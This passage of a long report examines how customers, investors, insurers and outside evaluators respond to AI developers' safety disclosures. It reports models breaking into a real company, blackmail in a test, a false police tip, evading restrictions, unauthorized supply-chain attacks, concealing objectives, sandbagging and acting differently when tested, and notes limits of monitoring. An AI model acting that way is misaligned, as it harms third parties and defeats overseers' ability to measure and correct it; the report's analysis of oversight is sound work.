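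The timing doesn't fit a simple reaction to the disclosures. An estimate by You and Bye put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in late August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. If both figures are right, OpenAI added up to $10 billion in annualized revenue in the weeks after its most serious admissions, and growth stopped only after that. Customers with long contracts might have reacted later, but their reaction would be hard to separate from the effects of other events in the autumn.

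Prices were also falling quickly. Kharazian found that the average price of AI use fell 21% in a month. If OpenAI's prices fell by the same amount while its revenue stayed flat, customers must have bought more:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 1.27

That would be 27% more use, which is not a boycott. The 21% is an average across the models that Ramp's customers buy, so OpenAI's own figure may differ.

Some customers had started looking for savings before the break-in. In June, Quartz (2026) described companies cutting their spending on both OpenAI and Anthropic, including the startup Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) suggested that engineers' holidays and price cuts explained a dip in spending in August. In October, Kharazian (2026) warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheap new models would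 threaten both companies' growth.

A few big customers can also move the total. In Ramp's data, about 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined business revenue. If that 1% cut its spending by 5%, the combined revenue would fall by 4%, assuming other customers' spending stayed the same.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't help much in measuring the effect of disclosure, because both companies had been publishing bad news. In October, spending on Anthropic's models grew 0.5% and spending on OpenAI's grew 2.1%. Researchers would need a similar developer that had similar incidents and didn't disclose them, but they couldn't identify one because its incidents wouldn't be public.

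### Does it pay to admit faults?

In signaling theory, a company's candour can earn trust because it harms the company. An admission brings bad headlines, angry officials and sometimes a lawsuit, so it gives people some reason to believe the rest of what the company publishes.

An admission is a stronger reason to trust a developer if the fault would otherwise have stayed secret. Suppose admitting a fault costs a developer $10 million in lost business, and getting caught hiding it costs $50 million. Silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. OpenAI's agents had left evidence on a public wiki, and Hugging Face had already reported being broken into when OpenAI came forward. Anthropic's blackmail test took place inside the company and used invented emails, so the chance of exposure was close to zero. Publishing it was therefore much better evidence of candour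 than OpenAI's admissions, even though the incident was less serious.

By the same reasoning, a developer that reports its models' misbehaviour can end up worse off than a rival that stays silent, if the misbehaviour was unlikely to be exposed otherwise. When OpenAI chose to share incidents as part of a safety push, for example, the Daily Beast covered them under the headline *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident*.

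A developer with better monitoring can report more incidents even if its models misbehave less. If one developer has 20 incidents and catches 90% of them, it can report 18. If another has 60 and catches 10%, it can report only six. Someone who trusts the developer with fewer reports will trust the one with three times as many incidents. After its incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all training by trial and error, which should reduce misbehaviour in the long run but may well produce more embarrassing reports at first.

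There is little sign yet that customers favour developers that disclose less. SpaceXAI, which now sells Grok, gained more business customers on Ramp in October than either rival, rising 2.2 points to 6.3%, after xAI had tied for last place in the transparency index. But Kharazian attributes the gain to its coding tools and a popular consumer agent. Anthropic also gained 1.1 points in the month it reported the false police tip. Developers that reported misbehaviour have drawn criticism in headlines and official statements, but there is little evidence that they lost sales.

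### The charge of marketing

Some critics think developers don't mind causing alarm, because a frightening report advertises a powerful product. kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), a personal blog post, compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing "safety and security concerns" that seem dated today.

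The charge fits Mythos Preview better than the other cases. The skill that made it dangerous was also what the partners wanted, and Anthropic was selling successors by June 9, two months after the card came out. Anthropic says the software industry needed time to fix flaws in its software, and the public version did come with extra safeguards. The danger was also genuine, as another developer's models broke into a real company three months after the card came out.

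In August, OpenAI said it had paused some AI training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The pause cost OpenAI more money than a press release would have, but the company also presented it as proof that it was "pacing model development", so it had some publicity value.

Marketing is a poor explanation for why developers report smaller incidents. Claude sent the police a fake murder tip, for example, and Anthropic took two months to notice. Disclosing that is unlikely to attract customers. Such reports make a developer look careless, and a company that cared only about seeming powerful would leave them out.

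OpenAI has also worried about this suspicion. In July, shortly before it admitted its part in the break-in, it published an account of an internal model that had kept getting around its restrictions. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for taking the model offline and describing the problem in detail, but called the model "severely misaligned". He also reported that OpenAI had kept the post off its official account because it might look like "self-promotional hype". Keeping it off the account made the report look less like an advertisement, but probably also meant that fewer customers saw it.

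## How investors respond to safety disclosure

The stock market is a sensible place to look for a reaction to safety reports because a share price can move within minutes of a disclosure, while sales figures can take months to show that customers have lost trust. Shareholders also have a reason to care about safety that most customers lack, since they own the company that would have to pay for a lawsuit or withdraw a banned model. But share prices also move for many reasons unrelated to safety.

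### Measuring a reaction

Economists usually deal with this problem by running an event study. They use past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then calculate its abnormal return on the day of the news, which is the part that the market doesn't explain:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

R is the share's actual return that day and Rm is the market's. β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat.

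Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer publishes a worrying system card on a day when the market rises 1%, and its shares rise 0.5%. Its α is 0.02% and its β is 1.5:

AR = 0.5 − (0.02 + 1.5 × 1) = −1.02%

The shares rose, but by about 1 percentage point less than usual on such a day. For a company worth $200 billion, that is a gain about $2 billion smaller than usual.

A one-day drop of 1.02 points could easily be chance if the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 points on ordinary days. Researchers therefore average many events. They would need about 16 cards with this effect for the average drop to be twice its standard error (2 ÷ √16 = 0.5).

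Sixteen system cards wouldn't be enough to detect a share price reaction if the developer is part of a much larger company. Suppose Google's AI models make up 10% of the value of its parent, Alphabet, and a bad card makes them worth 2% less. Alphabet's share price should then fall by only 0.2%, and with the same daily noise in the price, researchers would need about 400 cards to detect the fall.

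System cards also tend to come out on the same day as the model, and model releases move share prices on their own. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that companies whose shares move closely with AI stocks had higher returns than companies whose shares don't, and that the gap was larger around major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An event study of a system card published at launch would also pick up the effect of the model release.

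News about one AI company can also move the shares of others. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, cites the fall in shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer after an Anthropic announcement. If a safety report lowers share prices across the market, subtracting the market's return from a company's return removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

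Private companies have no daily price at all, which still rules out OpenAI. Anthropic listed its shares only on November 19, 2026.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.86% on a day when the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026).

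If Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq (a β of 1), the abnormal return was about 14.4%. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate β properly, but even a β of 3 would leave an abnormal return of 11.5%.

The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions analysis suggesting that Anthropic's shares rose 16% because investors reward safety. 정 also notes that bargain hunters may have bought the shares, which had fallen below their offer price the week before.

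A better explanation, given by Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, is a rumour of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement on the subject. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%, and a six-week delay at Anthropic gives investors little reason to buy those. Anthropic's shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei announced anything, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

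The episode is slightly better evidence against the opposite view, that investors will punish a developer for slowing down. A week earlier, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) pointed out that models held back for safety bring in no revenue. No crash followed Amodei's post, though excitement about encryption could have hidden a smaller fall.

### Event studies of other AI news

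Researchers have run event studies on related kinds of news, but none of the following isolates the effect of a system card.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents and found losses of up to $89.78 million. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the largest loss would be about 0.006% of its value, far too small to see in its share price.

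Companies can lose value even when their AI news isn't about a failure. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, examined 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return was −0.176% over three days, equivalent to a loss of $176 million for a company worth $100 billion. So if shares dip after a safety report, some of the dip may be unrelated to safety.

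A study by Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk (cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). This might mean that investors trust companies that warned them.

But the same pattern would appear even if disclosure built no trust. Suppose an incident would cost either of two companies $10 billion. Investors in the first company had no warning and put the chance at 5%, so its share price already reflects an expected loss of $0.5 billion. When the incident happens, the company loses the other $9.5 billion. Investors in the second company read a warning and put the chance at 30%, so they had already marked the company down by $3 billion. It loses only $7 billion on the day, even though its investors are no more forgiving.

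### Valuations and disclosure records

Another approach is to compare investors' valuation of each developer with how much it discloses. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the values at which Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public. OpenAI last completed a funding round in March, according to *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (AiSeek, 2026), a fairly weak source.

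| Company | Latest completed valuation | Transparency index, 2025 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | $1.77 trillion, June | 14 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion, November | 46 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion, March | 35 |

SpaceX, the company behind Grok, has the worst disclosure record and the highest valuation of the companies compared. But that valuation includes its rocket business, so it is weak evidence of what investors think of Grok.

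Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare. Anthropic discloses more and is worth more, but it has also grown extremely fast. Oreskovic reports that its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Investors would pay a lot for that growth even if Anthropic had never published a system card. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers might value its safety reports, but they might also just like its coding models.

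Investors look at how Anthropic governs itself. Before Anthropic's listing, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, graded it in five categories: capital efficiency, quality of revenue, computing power, governance and competitive advantage. Safety disclosure was not a category, and the governance grade of 8.0 concerned matters such as whether the founders would keep control.

OpenAI's valuation target has moved both up and down since the company began reporting its agents' misbehaviour. In September it sought about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), and by late October it had cut the target to $1.25 trillion. Investors may have worried about the incidents, but the talks were still under way, and targets can change during negotiations for many reasons. The lower target is still 47% above the March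 valuation, though investors may agree to less.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to it. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors. The risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

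Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, and that its models' capabilities might improve faster than its safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Anthropic's admission that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This admission matters for anyone who relies on system cards. Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

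Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), who reads the prospectus as closely as he reads system cards, disagrees. He says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. They can both be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan also reports, that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

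Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite 90 pages of warnings. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83, before an extra allotment. Including the private share sale that accompanied the listing, it raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Perhaps investors admired the frankness, but they may also have known about these risks for years or treated the warnings as standard legal language.

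Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. The filing has this focus mostly because American law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to other people therefore has to be disclosed only if it might eventually cost the company money.

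Allmendinger and colleagues measured how much this rule leaves out. They matched AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), using language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the filings before and after. In half of these cases, the company didn't disclose that type of risk in either filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. For example, Alphabet had warned about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

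These figures probably overstate how much the companies disclose, because a vague sentence about AI in general could count as a warning. System cards cover some of the harms that filings omit. For example, a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons mainly concerns harm to people who don't own the developer's shares.

### The cost of a false statement

Developers can also face legal action for misleading investors, which should make what they tell investors more believable. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warning about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability.

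A company can face liability for leaving out a serious risk but rarely does for warning about one that never materializes, so its safest course is to list everything. Readers can then be fairly confident that the company isn't hiding a worse risk it knows about, but they can't tell which of the listed risks it takes seriously.

Allmendinger and colleagues describe research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of how exposed they were. AI warnings may also be becoming less informative about actual risk, since the share of S&P 500 companies that list AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

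The SEC has punished some companies for "AI washing", or making false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants, which needed human help with most orders. None of these cases was about a safety test. Fines of this size would also be trivial for a frontier developer, and a shareholder lawsuit is probably a bigger threat.

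Anthropic's listing may matter more than any of these cases. A listed company can face fraud claims if its public statements mislead investors, even if it made them outside its official filings. A false statement in a system card is therefore riskier for Anthropic now than it was in October. That could make its future cards more credible, or just more cautiously worded.

The SEC has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules. Allmendinger and colleagues find that companies currently report fewer than 2% of AI incidents in their filings. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to treat serious AI incidents like cyberattacks, which companies must report within four days if they are important to investors. But such a rule would miss cases like Claude's false murder tip, which did too little financial damage to matter to shareholders.

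### Shareholder votes

Shareholders who want more disclosure can propose it at a company's annual meeting. In 2024, the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The proposals won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and about 43% at Netflix. Both failed, but that is a lot of support for proposals management opposed. The votes show that many shareholders wanted more openness about AI, but not that they wanted system cards, since neither company was a frontier developer and the federation was mainly concerned about workers.

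Shareholder votes have less influence at the companies that publish system cards. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, so other shareholders can't pass anything without them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares.

### Insurers

If an insurer charged a developer a lower premium because of a good safety report, that would be strong evidence of trust, because the insurer would lose money if the report was wrong. Insurers also have the staff to read a 200-page safety report.

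The risks that take up much of a frontier system card may be too large to insure. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. If so, a better test result could mean that a catastrophe is less likely, yet insurers might still refuse to cover it.

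Smaller risks are easier to insure. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when a company's AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool itself before offering cover. Like other business buyers, an insurer can't learn from a system card how a tool will perform for a particular company.

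## Whether the reports can be believed, and what outside evaluators add

Most people who rely on a system card can't repeat its tests. They can judge how well its evidence supports its conclusions, or rely on an outside evaluator who has seen more evidence. For example, outside testers have published results that bear on OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra for hacking.

### From threshold to rating

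Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company couldn't rule out this level. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical in the system card.

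Some of the test results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. On a separate set of attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

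That is a big improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra meets the Critical threshold, because the threshold has no pass mark and Astra failed every challenge in the hardest group. Other results are closer to what the threshold describes. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by Gooding on a security vendor's blog, reports that Astra found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browser and operating system targets by itself.

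| Step | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Its wording | How OpenAI interprets "many" and "hardened" |
| Test | The tester's description | How hard the challenges are and how well the tester ran them |
| Result | The published scores for both models | Any results that OpenAI left out |
| Rating | Whether the scores make it plausible | How OpenAI weighed the evidence |

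A careful reader could therefore conclude that the rating is plausible, but not much more than that.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later provided stronger evidence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to compromise it. The Astra results match the second way of reaching Critical fairly closely, and AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating for both models.

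Models have improved quickly at this kind of task. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete a 32-step attack on an earlier, easier network, and AISI found that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. But the December test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The institute tested Astra with its safeguards off and confirmed that the model is dangerous. This result doesn't show whether Astra is safe to release with the safeguards on. Customers and the public depend on OpenAI's claim that it is, and OpenAI has more reason to exaggerate that claim than to exaggerate the danger.

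Gooding quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra excels at "respecting task boundaries". But in September, AISI reported that in other simulated tests Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. Both reports can be true, since a model might respect limits more in ordinary work than in hacking tests. But a customer who read only OpenAI's description would have formed too favorable a view of Astra.

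### Reviews of the documents

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) reviews eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The main criterion was whether an outside reader could follow the reasoning from the capability tested to the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. The review evaluates how well each document is argued, not which model is safest.

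Samadi found some good examples. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of ability with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and said it had added stronger protections for that reason. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model separated the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. OpenAI warned in its card for o1 that its tests gave only a lower bound on risk, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability.

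The weaker passages gave conclusions without enough of the reasoning behind them. The GPT-4o card, for example, summed up the model's risk as "medium", a label readers can remember long after they have forgotten the test. Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro stated that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels, but readers needed a separate report to learn what those levels were. Samadi also warns that a very thorough report can make people confident before they understand its limits.

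No one seems to have published a count of how often the evidence in system cards supports their conclusions. The closest thing is a pair of reviews by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of the section of Anthropic's risk reports on the danger that AI will automate research.

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and crude answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, and that it agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't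 automate research in key fields.

The reviewers had also seen more than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they drew on an earlier review for which Anthropic had shared with them a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of a report.

In November, METR reviewed the same section of the August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It had a serious objection in each review, first to the case for the main conclusion and then to the threshold judgement. Two reviews of one company are a small sample, and Anthropic chose to allow them, so developers that refuse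 such reviews might do worse.

### How an accurate report can mislead

The August report is also an example of selective reporting. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was not clearly false, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

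Choosing which results to report can have a much bigger effect. Suppose a model has only a 30% chance of getting through a test without a serious failure, and the developer runs the test five times. The chance of having at least one clean run to report is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The card could describe only the clean run and still be entirely true. These reviews contain no accusation that a developer has done this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many runs there were.

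Developers also change their tests between releases, often for good reason, but this makes it hard to tell whether a model is safer than the last one. For example, Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, so that test can't show whether a later model is better at hacking. Evaluators can solve this by running the old model on the new test, as Irregular and the UK institute both did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between companies are harder. Samadi notes that some of the scores Google gives for rival models came from the rivals' own reports, so the test conditions may have been different.

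A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it takes for real work. The developer would measure:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave 10% of the time with customers, more than three times as often as the card suggests.

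The numbers above are invented, but the problem is real. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. A model could also misbehave more in a test because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt, so bad results are harder to interpret too, including the unauthorized attacks in the UK institute's simulations.

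Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. OpenAI has given several outside testers access to this reasoning, partly so they could spot models that underperform on purpose. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so this check may be getting weaker as it becomes more important.

The biggest omission may be models that have no card. A developer normally publishes a card when it releases a model, but its staff may use the model for months before that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model. For example, monitoring doesn't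 help if it covers only some of the places where staff run the model.

Outside evaluators can publish reports on unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report.

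### Safetywashing

Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents work or documents as evidence of safety even though they show little about it. A developer could do this with a test that any modern model would pass, or with an outside reviewer who never objects. Long reports make it easier, because few readers will notice which of a hundred tests matter.

Amodei promised to embed evaluators such as METR in Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In response, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't properly independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

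The point about authority seems right, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. The point about independence is more debatable. Friendship could make reviewers gentler, and two reviews that agree with the company's main conclusion might look like a sign of that. But METR also publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned its judgement on a threshold, which would be unlikely if its reviews were only for show.

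Developers have replied to such doubts partly by conceding them. Anthropic said in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing tests were limited as indicators of what models can do or how safe they are. This was candid, but it is also a reason to be careful with the test results Anthropic has published since.

Developers also reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) addresses trust more directly, saying the company hopes outside tests will "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards.

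One way to distinguish a real evaluation from safetywashing is to ask whether a bad result would have changed anything. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a risk, and OpenAI's Critical rating required safeguards even for Astra's use inside the company. When a card reports a test without a threshold, it is much harder to tell what the result would change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

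Outside testers used to have much less freedom. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required them to get written approval before publishing and to keep anything they learned from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, but readers couldn't be sure whether it had also blocked unfavorable reports.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

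A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details differ between assessors:

| Arrangement | Access | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | "Employee-like", for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and researchers, for six staff over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
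| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible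 partners but thought the pilot clearly fell short of Altman's pledge.

The limit on unreleased models is probably the most important one. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI can use, but the public won't see the results. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. These models don't have system cards, so the public still won't get the safety information that a card would provide.

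Apollo's rule about employees could also hide a lot from readers. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning from its monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers would learn only that there was something OpenAI wouldn't confirm.

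Payment is less of a problem than it might seem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it got free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI offered all its outside assessors payment that didn't depend on the results, and some declined. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer, because it needs permission to come back.

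Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and was turned down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from its findings than from those of an assessor whose main job is to report to the public.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a model misleads its users, who could protect themselves if they knew. Outside reports are already slow. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under eleven weeks, so a four-month assessment may end after customers have switched models. It could still help them decide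 how far to believe the developer's next system card.

### What redaction leaves

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

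Readers can't check much of the evidence behind these reports. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is believable, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

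Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which is broader than the "narrow" redactions it described in October. But METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. This makes the redactions much less harmful, because readers know how much they are missing. METR had started work two months before the October announcement, so its next report will be a better test of the new terms.

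An assessment like this mostly moves the reader's trust from the developer to the evaluator. That helps if the evaluator is more trustworthy, and METR has less to gain from a flattering report than Anthropic does. But the reader still has to trust someone instead of checking the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers can't repeat a study if they can't see most of its key evidence.

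There is no published evidence yet on whether customers trust Anthropic or OpenAI more because of their evaluators. Experiments suggest that a label from a respected certifier can raise people's ratings of a product, but an embedded evaluator doesn't produce a label, and most customers have probably never heard of METR.

### Certified websites that were less trustworthy

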